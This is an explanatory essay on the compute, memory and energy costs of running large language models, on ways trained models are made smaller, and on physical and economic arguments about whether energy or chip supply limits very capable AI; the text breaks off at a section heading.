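# Compute and energy limits on very capable AI, and how trained models are made smaller

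## What it takes to run a trained model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It consists of a fixed design and a very large set of numbers, called parameters. It produces output one token at a time, where a token is a short unit of text, often a word or part of one. Developers train the model by running it over trillions of tokens and repeatedly making small adjustments to the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. After training, the parameters no longer change. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Unlike training, inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and every question requires computation, memory and electricity.

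Some authors infer a limit on AI from this running cost. They argue that a very capable system would cost so much to run that nobody could build it, afford it, or run more than a few of them. The argument applies most strongly to extreme machine intelligence, meaning an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than any human or than humanity as a whole. The track record of shrinking models counts against it, since a smaller or cheaper model can usually do later what a large trained model can do today. Both claims depend on what a running model uses up.

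### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers count computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Two approximations cover most purposes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave an early derivation of the number of operations each one requires. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. For each token, the forward pass multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *All the Transformer Math You Need to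 Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, shows that this pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the computer needs two derivatives for each table, one with respect to the parameters and one with respect to the inputs, and each takes as much arithmetic as the original multiplication. The backward pass therefore adds four operations, bringing the training total to six per active parameter for each token.

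A model must therefore process three times as many tokens as it was trained on before inference has used as much arithmetic as training did. Popular models reach that point. According to *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), cumulative inference costs are comparable to training costs and in some cases higher.

The approximations leave out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares a token with the tokens before it. That compute grows with the length of the text. By the textbook's estimate, attention in a large model uses as much compute as everything else combined only at around 64,000 tokens. Small models reach that point with shorter texts. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), which uses the inference rule to compare terse models with wordy ones, acknowledges that the rule already understates the compute used by a 4-billion-parameter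 model writing answers of about 1,300 tokens.

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some of them. Each layer has many parallel blocks, called experts, in place of one large block, and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The French developer Mistral's Small 4 model has 128 experts and uses 4 for any one token, so about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active parameters, but the memory required depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts.

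### Why writing waits on memory

Memory bandwidth often limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does. The chip stores the parameters in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before it can use them; memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can move each second. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens in parallel, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches for hundreds or thousands of tokens. When the model generates text, it has to finish each token before it can start the next. For a single user, the chip therefore fetches every active parameter to produce just one token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

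Erdil's model starts from the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with short texts. The time for one step of writing is the longer of these two:

reading time = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × parameters × batch size ÷ FLOP per second

Batch size is the number of separate texts that the chip advances at once. It affects only the arithmetic time, since the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. As long as reading takes longer than arithmetic, another user adds almost no time, and the cost per token falls in proportion to the number of users. The saving stops when the two times are equal. For Google's TPU v5e chip, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* calculates that this happens at 240 texts, and in a timing test on a small model, output per second rose up to a batch of about 240. The price of a token therefore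 depends heavily on how many people are using the model at the same moment.

The key-value cache complicates this. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, the model stores a record of every earlier token and consults it at each step. The record takes

2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × heads × layers × tokens,

where the heads are the parallel units that carry out attention, and the 2 stands for the two lists, keys and values. For Llama 2 13B, a dense model of 13 billion parameters from Meta, a text of 8,192 tokens needs 6.7 GB of cache. The parameters at 16 bits need 26 GB, so four such texts outweigh the model itself. And users cannot share a cache as they share parameters, because each has a different text. The textbook calculates what this does to the output of eight TPU v5e chips, first with the cache as it is and then with a cache one fifth the size:

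| Texts at once | Tokens per second, full cache | Tokens per second, cache one fifth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 240 |
| 16 | 788 | 2,212 |
| 64 | 923 | 3,757 |
| 240 | 964 | 4,529 |

These are theoretical ceilings, and some of the rows are hypothetical because the batches would not fit on the eight chips. The chips have room for only about 16 texts with the full cache and fewer than 240 with the smaller one. Still, the full cache removes most of the benefit of batching, and the smaller cache restores it.

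Designers have responded by shrinking the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, stores its cache in compressed form. By the figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 MB. That is about a twenty-fourth of what Llama 2 13B needs, even though Kimi K2.6 has nearly 80 times as many parameters. Part of the saving comes from storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16.

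An operator can make a model write faster, at a higher cost per token, by spreading it over more chips. But the chips must then exchange partial results several times per layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Beyond some point, adding chips makes the model slower. In Erdil's simplified estimate for many chips, serving at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as serving at the lowest possible cost. The estimate is crude but matches the market fairly well. For two Llama 3 models, the fastest commercial provider came within a factor of two of the speeds he calculated.

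### A worked example

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters in total and 50 billion active. Mistral Large 4 is a real example, with a trillion parameters and about 49 billion active, according to Gerke's *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*.

At 16 bits, each parameter takes 2 bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters fills 2 TB of memory. At 4 bits it fills 500 GB. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists 186 GB of usable memory for the GB200, a current NVIDIA chip. The parameters alone therefore take up eleven chips at 16 bits and three at 4 bits. NVIDIA sells these chips in racks of 72, with 13.4 TB of memory in total, so even the 16-bit version leaves most of a rack free for caches.

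Each token takes 2 × 50 billion, or 100 billion, FLOP. The GB200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and draws up to 1,200 watts. Each token therefore takes ten microseconds and, at full power, 0.012 joules (a joule is one watt for one second). With 16-bit numbers the chip is four times slower, so each token takes 0.048 joules. No real service uses this little energy, because the calculation assumes that the chip's arithmetic units are never idle.

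Energy use per token is highest when the system serves a single user. For each token the chips must fetch the 50 billion active parameters, which occupy 25 GB at 4 bits each. This takes about 3 milliseconds of chip time at 8 TB per second. If the chips draw full power during the fetch, the token uses nearly 4 joules, about 300 times the floor. Batching closes this gap more slowly than in a dense model, because different users' tokens go to different experts and, with many users, the chips end up reading almost the whole 500 GB at every step. By Erdil's formula, a dense model on this chip would need to process about 310 texts at once to keep the arithmetic units busy. The example model needs twenty times that, about 6,250, unless the operator fills the idle time with other work, such as reading new prompts.

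Energy use in practice lies in between. Epoch AI estimated that one GB200 rack serving Kimi K2.6, which has 32 billion active parameters, would produce about 400,000 output tokens per second for users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. Dividing the power of the rack's 72 chips by that number gives 0.22 joules per output token, including the energy for reading the prompt. Scaling up to the example model's 50 billion active parameters gives roughly 0.3. This estimate is good to an order of magnitude at best. Before Epoch AI calibrated its throughput model against 111 benchmark runs, the model overestimated real output fivefold on average, and the largest of those runs used far fewer chips than a full rack. The estimate also leaves out cooling and everything else in the building. Long prompts change the energy per token far more than any of these factors. By the same estimates, prompts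 of 128,000 tokens cut the output of a given number of chips about fortyfold, which would put the example model above 10 joules per output token.

At 0.3 joules per token, a million tokens use about 0.08 kilowatt-hours, which would cost less than one cent at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Gerke reports that Mistral charges a little over two euros for a million output tokens of Large 4. Electricity is therefore a small part of the price for a model of this size, and the larger part presumably pays for chips, staff and buildings.

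### Four ways for a model to get "smaller"

People who say that models are getting smaller can mean several unrelated things. One is compression, in which engineers take a trained model and store its parameters in fewer bits (quantisation) or remove some of them (pruning). The 4-bit version in the example is a quantised model. Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs and the data traffic that slows down text generation, often without retraining, but it can also reduce performance. Mistral warns that the 4-bit version of its Large 3 model performs worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens, for which it recommends the 8-bit version.

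In distillation, engineers train a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Someone must first pay to train the teacher. The student may have a quite different design. The simplest method is to generate text with the teacher and train the student on it. Other methods use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

A developer can also make the next model smaller from the start, without first training a larger one, and make up for its size with more training data. This is called overtraining. It uses more compute in training than that quality requires, but less each time the model is used. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the standard recipe advises, because that recipe counts only the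 compute used in training.

Finally, an operator can serve a model more cheaply without shrinking or otherwise changing it. Two ways are to batch requests and to keep the cache of a conversation so the model doesn't have to reprocess it at every turn. Another is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI puts the gain from this at a factor of 3 for the writing stage and 1.6 to 2 overall.

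Strictly speaking, only compression and distillation shrink a trained model, since both turn a finished large model into a smaller one that does most of the same work. Falling prices are not proof of such shrinking, because any of the four routes can lower a price. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, counts both overtraining and distillation among the likely reasons why the models after GPT-4 had fewer parameters.

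A lower cost per token does not guarantee a lower cost per correct answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* measures cost per correct answer, which is the cost per token times the number of tokens in an answer, divided by the share of answers that are right. If a small model costs a tenth as much per token as a larger one, but writes five times as many tokens and is right half as often, each correct answer costs the same as with the larger model.

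### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The claim that the compute and energy needed to run AI limit it is just as ambiguous. In its strongest form, it says that a system is physically impossible because it would need more energy, or give off more heat, than any feasible installation could handle. Arguments that apply an energy equation to superintelligence try to show this. The claim has to hold for every possible way of doing the job, so a single sufficiently efficient design would refute it, whether engineers produce that design by shrinking a large model or by another method.

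High cost is a lesser obstacle because falling chip prices could remove it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If that continued, and chips stayed the main expense, a system that costs ten times too much today would become affordable in about six years without any change to the model. Shrinking the model would shorten the wait. The acceptable cost also depends on the value of the work, so a user may be willing to pay far more to design a drug than to answer an email.

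The number of copies of a system that can run at once is a separate limit. All users of a rack share one set of parameters, so each additional copy, meaning another worker busy with its own task, needs only its own cache and its share of the reading and arithmetic. At 400,000 tokens per second, a rack could keep at most about 11,000 copies of Kimi K2.6 writing at 35 tokens per second each, roughly the slowest pace that Epoch AI thinks users will accept. Running more copies takes more racks, and their supply is finite. It is growing quickly but not instantly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. The supply of racks can therefore limit the number of copies even when each copy is cheap to run and the laws of physics would allow more. If a model needs a tenth of the memory traffic and arithmetic, the same racks can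 run about ten times as many copies. Whether the shortage then eases depends on how much new work people find for the extra copies.

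## Energy limits derived from physics and from the brain

The most explicit attempt to show that superintelligence is physically out of reach is *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023). It uses an equation with four terms to estimate that a machine able to outthink all of humanity would need trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. The estimate is for one system, not a population of them, and applies only to today's semiconductor chips. Stiefel and Coggan do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and suggest that machines made of organic molecules might achieve it.

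The equation is

power needed = E × f × G × s

| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| E, power of one human brain | 12 W | Physiology |
| f, how many times more energy chips need than brains for the same work | 2.7 × 10¹³ | A simulation of mouse brain tissue |
| G, number of human brains to match | 8 × 10⁹ | World population in 2022 |
| s, margin of superiority | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours |

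The product is 7.78 × 10²⁴ W, about 2% of the Sun's output. If the machine has to surpass only one person, G is 1 and the result falls to about 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W. That is still about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in early 2022, which was 1.2 × 10¹² W. The chimpanzee comparison behind s is loose, but a factor of 3 makes little difference to a result this large. The single-brain result is so large because of f.

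### Where the inefficiency factor comes from

Stiefel and Coggan took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its cells and molecules. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kW, and the computer needed more than eight hours to work through one second of brain activity. That comes to 7.8 × 10⁹ joules. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 times as many, so simulating one second of its activity would take 7.8 × 10¹³ joules if energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The brain itself uses 12 joules in that second, which makes f 6.5 × 10¹², about a quarter of the published value.

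The error is in an intermediate step. Stiefel and Coggan first compared power, 2.7 GW for the scaled-up simulation against 12 W for the brain, and gave the ratio as 9 × 10⁸ instead of 2.25 × 10⁸. They then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation runs that much slower than a real brain, and the error carried through to both results. The corrected figures are 1.9 × 10²⁴ W for all of humanity and 2.3 × 10¹⁴ W for one brain. The second is still nearly 200 times the American capacity, so their conclusion still holds.

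The brain's own power, E, does not affect the result. Since f is the power the chips need divided by E, multiplying f by E gives the power the chips need, whether E is 12 W or the 10 or 20 W that other authors use. The share of the 12 W that goes on thinking does not matter either, because the electricity bill for chips depends on the chips and the amount of computation. Stiefel and Coggan argue that part of the 12 W only keeps the cells alive, so the true gap is wider than f suggests. There is some evidence that thinking hard adds little. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports a review in which the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues found that effortful tasks use only 5% more energy than rest.

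### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

The Blue Brain figure is the energy needed to simulate neurons in detail. To derive a limit on intelligence from it, Stiefel and Coggan must also assume that any machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computation as the brain's cells do. They accept that the machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they hold to this assumption because a single neuron is already a complicated device. They argue that the simplified neurons of most large simulations "will certainly not suffice". They estimate that leaving out biological detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000, which would still leave the machine far out of reach.

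They support the premise by pointing out that a car, though different from an ox, does the same work when it pulls a cart a given distance. But in this comparison, f corresponds to the energy needed to simulate the ox, muscle fibre by muscle fibre, rather than the work of pulling the cart. A computer running that simulation would use far more energy than a car.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method counts the operations needed to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what they accomplish, and gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. A second method takes a part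 of the brain whose job artificial networks can already roughly do, such as the visual cortex, and scales the networks' computation up to the whole brain. He gives this method less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does or how typical it is. A third method uses the physics of heat, and a fourth, which he discusses only briefly, uses the brain's internal communication. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and gives a probability of under 10% that more than 10²¹ is needed.

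These estimates are uncertain. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates. His figures also assume ample memory and bandwidth, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. But he was estimating how much computing power would be enough, and a design unlike the brain might need less.

The Blue Brain simulation, scaled up to a human brain running at normal speed, would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second. That is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate and 400 times the level he thinks unlikely to be necessary.

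NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 W. It therefore does one brain's worth of arithmetic on Carlsmith's central estimate. (The newer GB200 needs about 480 W for the same amount.) Keeping Stiefel and Coggan's margin of three, and their 8 billion brains, the power needed would be as follows, where a terawatt (TW) is 10¹² W:

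| Computation per brain | One system, three times a brain | Three times all of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 21 W | 0.17 TW |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2.1 kW | 17 TW |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 210 kW | 1,700 TW |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 2.1 GW | 17 million TW |
| Stiefel and Coggan, corrected | 230 TW | 1.9 trillion TW |

Energy rules out a single system only in the last row. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the system draws about as much power as a kettle, and its electricity costs around $1,800 a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at 10²¹ FLOP per second, it could run on the output of two large power stations.

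The claim about all of humanity is better supported. Average world electricity use is roughly 3.5 TW, and a comment in the forum thread *USD250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* puts total production at under 5 TW. One brain-equivalent for every person would need 17 TW, about five times the electricity people now use, so nobody could run that many on today's chips.

But a superintelligence probably does not have to match 8 billion brains. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the word for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The estimate for an organisation of 100,000 people, including the threefold margin, is 210 MW. Stiefel and Coggan multiply by the number of people, although they say that a group's output does not grow in proportion to its size.

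### What present systems imply

If intelligence needed as much computation as Blue Brain's method implies, one brain would take about 420 million H100s, drawing some 300 GW. Blue Brain's own hardware would need far more power, because H100s do about 260 times as many operations per joule, partly by using numbers with fewer bits. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or about 10 GW at most. On the same premise, all the world's AI chips together would then have supplied a thirtieth of the computation needed for one human brain. Even if their power use has grown tenfold since, they would supply about a third.

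Yet Genewein and colleagues list many results that AI systems have produced using a small part of that hardware. They include a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proposed computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. One project translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Some of the mathematical results are candidates that others may still overturn, and some of the runs were expensive. Still, it is hard to believe that these systems have only a tiny fraction of the computation that intelligent work requires.

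When the trillion-parameter example model from the previous section writes 35 tokens a second, it does 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, about a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate. At 0.3 joules per token, the chips use about 10 W, which is roughly the power of a brain, though this energy figure is good only to an order of magnitude. Such a model is not the equal of a person in general, but it writes faster than any person can.

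Stiefel and Coggan anticipated the reply by excluding success in limited domains, such as chess or written text, and counting only a machine that replicates the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation to new situations. They wrote in 2023 that building a footpath demands more computation than any AI system could perform. Today they could say that proofs and computer code are closer to chess than to footpaths, since the machine can use a formal checker to find out whether it has succeeded.

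This answer has some merit, because research mathematics and software are much easier to check than most of what people do. But it narrows the conclusion. A system might surpass every human organisation in mathematics, programming and finding security holes while remaining poor at laying paving stones, and the energy argument would not rule this out. Even if physical skill and adaptation need far more computation than proofs do, that gives no reason to think they need the amount a molecular simulation of neurons uses.

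### Landauer's limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for one kind of step in a computation. When a computer erases a bit, something that could have been 0 or 1 becomes definitely 0, so the memory has half as many possible states as before. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total entropy fall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory lost, in the form of heat. The minimum, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived, is

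energy per erased bit ≥ k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, compared this with about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for one switching event in a modern computer. He called the gap about 10,000-fold, although his two figures give 3,500. A whole arithmetic operation involves many such events. Forethought assumes that an ideal chip would erase about 10 bits for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It assumes that present chips manage about 10¹³, although the GB200 approaches that level only with 4-bit numbers. The limit is about 3 million times higher than this assumed level.

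At that ceiling, the power needed for three times humanity would fall from 17 TW to about 0.8 MW, so Landauer's limit does not rule out a machine on that scale. Takahashi also concluded that physical law does not prohibit an ordinary consumer device with the brain's computing capacity. He added that going far beyond human performance would take a great deal of energy on conventional digital computers. Those machines use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires.

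Carlsmith's third method uses Landauer's limit to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. At body temperature, 12 W is enough to erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits per second. The scaled-up Blue Brain simulation performs 100 times as many operations per second. If each operation corresponded to at least one irreversible step in the brain, the brain would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Unless the brain does much of its computing reversibly, at least 99% of the simulation's arithmetic must therefore be overhead from imitating biology on a computer. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, partly because the link between erased bits and FLOP is open to dispute.

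Reversible computing would go below the limit by not erasing anything. In a reversible step, the output always determines the input, so the machine loses no information and there is no minimum heat it must release. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives a simple case in which a machine copies data into a blank memory with an operation that it could also run backwards. In principle, this copying can release as little heat as one likes. But the machine must blank the memory before using it again, and blanking releases the Landauer amount of heat per bit. A reversible computer therefore has to undo its intermediate results by running its steps in reverse, which takes extra time and hardware. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such machines could ever run fast enough.

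Takahashi and Hayashi treat the limit, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, as a reference point far above what any present hardware achieves. They want to compare real systems by bits per joule under fixed accounting rules, and they warn that the results hold only for a given benchmark.

An energy limit on intelligence itself needs a rule that ties intelligence to erased bits. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, assumed one. If a system's intelligence, measured as a weighted score over a set of tasks, is at most α times the number of irreversible operations it performs, then over a period τ

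power ≥ intelligence × k × T × ln 2 ÷ (α × τ)

The minimum power in Perrier's formula depends on α, the amount of intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. Perrier gives no value for α, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a figure in watts, and any software improvement that raises α lowers the minimum. He acknowledges that the link between irreversibility and intelligence is an assumption, which he bases on the idea that planning involves merging and discarding imagined futures. Stiefel and Coggan's premise amounts to fixing α at the level of a simulated brain.

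### How much room is left

Forethought tried to estimate how far AI could improve before it reaches physical limits. It called the result a rough note and said it was less confident than usual in the methods. It measured improvement in effective compute, the amount of computation that would be worth as much as the improved chips and software together.

Forethought estimates that better software could make AI training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. For GPT-6, which was unreleased at the time, it assumed 10²⁹ FLOP of training by extending the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation is as useful in the model as in the brain, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently, so matching them would gain 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because better data and algorithms could make AI learn more efficiently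 than the brain. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

This is the weakest of the three figures. It comes from comparing an extrapolated model with a guess about the brain, assuming for convenience that their operations are equally useful. The extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a matter of judgement. The calculation also concerns training, so it does not show that running a finished model could take a trillion times less energy.

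Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of a given ability about threefold a year. Combined with the growth in chip performance per dollar, this makes a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper to compute each year. If only the threefold reduction continued, a reduction of 12 orders of magnitude would take about 25 years, but researchers have measured the trend for only a few years. Genewein and colleagues also note that more advanced systems may need much more computation. They list energy among the factors that could slow progress but consider its importance an open question.

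For chips, Forethought's nearer figure is about 2 orders of magnitude. It comes from an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of technology can still become about 200 times more energy-efficient. This is the best grounded of the three figures because it concerns devices that engineers know how to analyse, though it is still a forecast. Starting from the 700-watt chip, a 200-fold gain would cut 17 TW to about 84 GW, or 2 to 3% of present electricity use.

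The larger figure for chips, about 6 orders of magnitude in total, is the distance to Landauer's limit. The calculation is sound, but it assumes a real chip could use little more than the theoretical minimum energy for each erased bit, with almost nothing extra for reliability, speed or wiring.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell argues that no conventional computer could come that close. In *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay from the online forum LessWrong, he adds up the costs that the simple formula leaves out. The first is reliability. A switch operating near Landauer's minimum, at about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong answer almost half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is still 1%, and dependable switching takes about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the minimum. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.)

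Cannell estimates that a signal in an ordinary wire or nerve fibre uses roughly this much energy again for every nanometre it travels. For the brain's full length of wiring at about 10 bits per second, that comes to 0.1 to 1 W. He also estimates that a synapse doing the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 charge carriers, adding another 0.1 to 1 W for the whole brain. The brain uses about 10 W, so it is within roughly one order of magnitude of his minimum. He estimates that AI chips are one or two orders of magnitude from their own limits and use about 30 times as much power as a brain for similar arithmetic.

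If Cannell is right, conventional hardware will have little room left to improve by the time AI matches the brain. He uses this to argue against the scenario in which an AI slightly smarter than people quickly redesigns its hardware and pulls millions of times ahead of them.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes the physics on each count. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. An 8-bit multiplication does not have to use analogue signals, and a digital one needs a minimum of about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires, which lose no energy to resistance, already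 work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

Cannell answered that he had only meant conventional, irreversible computers, the kind that people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so each time. This settles most of the dispute over physics, because his estimate then describes an engineering limit on ordinary electronics and does not change Landauer's limit. The estimate is still evidence against Forethought's 6 orders of magnitude, at least until someone builds practical reversible or superconducting computers, but it barely affects the 2 orders of magnitude for present technology.

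An engineering limit on the energy per operation, even if correct, would not limit the total power a machine can use. The brain had to evolve to run on about 10 W and be cooled through the skin, whereas a data centre can draw megawatts. Cannell calculates that a brain-like device running a million times faster than a brain would draw about 10 MW, and objects that something the size of a skull could not shed that much heat. A machine the size of a building does not have that problem, although its longer wires would make it somewhat slower and use some extra energy.

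His essay does show a weakness in the figure of 700 W per brain, which covers only arithmetic. A GPU of 2021 had less than a thousandth of the memory that a brain-sized network needs, so by his estimate the network has to be spread over about 1,000 GPUs. Fetching all the parameters from memory 100 times a second would take around 300 kW. Electricity for one such system would cost about $260,000 a year, which is expensive but would not rule out using it for valuable work. The 1,000 chips could also run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, since the copies share the parameters.

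The figure of 17 TW for a population of AI minds as large as humanity applies only if they are copies of one network or a few, because copies can share the work of fetching parameters. Eight billion different networks, each fetching its own parameters, would take 2,400 TW, even without any margin for exceeding human ability. A population of identical workers would therefore use far less energy than one as varied as humanity, but whether it would be as capable collectively is an open question.

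### How much heat the Earth can shed

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to shed this heat will become the main constraint on AI within decades. This limit applies to total computing on the planet, not to what a single system can do.

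Zhu and Zhu model the planet's heat output as today's level, minus the waste AI helps eliminate, plus the heat from AI itself. Better routes for cargo ships, for example, might save far more fuel than calculating them uses. The danger comes later, if cheaper production leads people to produce so much more that AI's own heat outgrows the savings. Zhu and Zhu say the total must stay below a limit, past which the climate would change abruptly, but they put no number on that limit, so their model cannot be used to estimate how close the planet is to it.

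The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a small percentage increase in heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of that percentage. By a rough calculation that ignores climate feedbacks, an extra 17 TW would warm the planet by about 0.01 °C, and warming it by 1 °C would take around 1,900 TW. That is close to the power needed to run 8 billion brain-equivalents at the top of Carlsmith's range, or 8 billion separate networks on Cannell's figures.

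The limit also depends on the source of the power. As Zhu and Zhu note, fossil and nuclear fuel add new heat, while solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Using solar and wind therefore loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. Forethought's estimate for growth in chip production assumes that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy that the economy now captures. If that baseline is the roughly 20 TW the world uses from all sources, this would take half of the sunlight that the planet absorbs, leaving little room for farms and forests.

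Moving the computers into orbit would keep their heat off the Earth, but in a vacuum they can lose it only by radiation. A surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre from one side, so each gigawatt of heat needs around two square kilometres of radiator. At 17 TW the radiators would cover 37,000 square kilometres, almost the area of Switzerland.

With exponential growth, AI could reach the heat limit sooner than these figures suggest. If AI chips used 10 GW at first and their power use doubled every year, it would reach 1,900 TW in less than 18 years. It would pass the world's present electricity use about halfway through that period, so a shortage of power stations would probably slow the growth first.

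## Economic models of AI research with a fixed supply of chips

If the supply of chips and electricity stopped growing, AI could still improve through better software, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI systems or more capable ones. Once those systems can do AI research, they can write still more efficient software, and progress might keep accelerating without new chips. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the two main obstacles are that a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once and that training each new generation of models may take months.

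AIs that can do research would be plentiful. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. But testing an idea for a better training method usually means training a model, which takes chips however clever the researcher is. Economists have tried to calculate how much this would hold back a very large AI workforce.

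### Labour and compute in one formula

Their usual tool is a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. For AI research it is

pace of progress = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Compute here means the chips available for experiments, and labour means the thinking done by people and AI systems. Both are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so today's pace is 1. The weight of compute, α, is between 0 and 1. Economists call this a function with constant elasticity of substitution, because ρ alone determines how easily one input can replace the other, at every scale. If ρ is 1, the two are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and no amount of labour can make up for a shortage of compute. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, compute^α × labour^(1 − α).

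Suppose that compute stays at 1, both weights are 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows, labour^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the sum inside the brackets approaches 0.5. The pace therefore cannot exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's, however much labour is added. If ρ is −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4 times today's pace. If ρ is 0, the pace is the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
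|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

The table doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. As the easy improvements run out, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, so progress slows once research effort stops growing. A negative ρ therefore rules out endless acceleration, but a large jump is still possible, since even a short period at 20 times today's pace could bring many years' worth of progress.

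### The dispute between Epoch AI and Forethought

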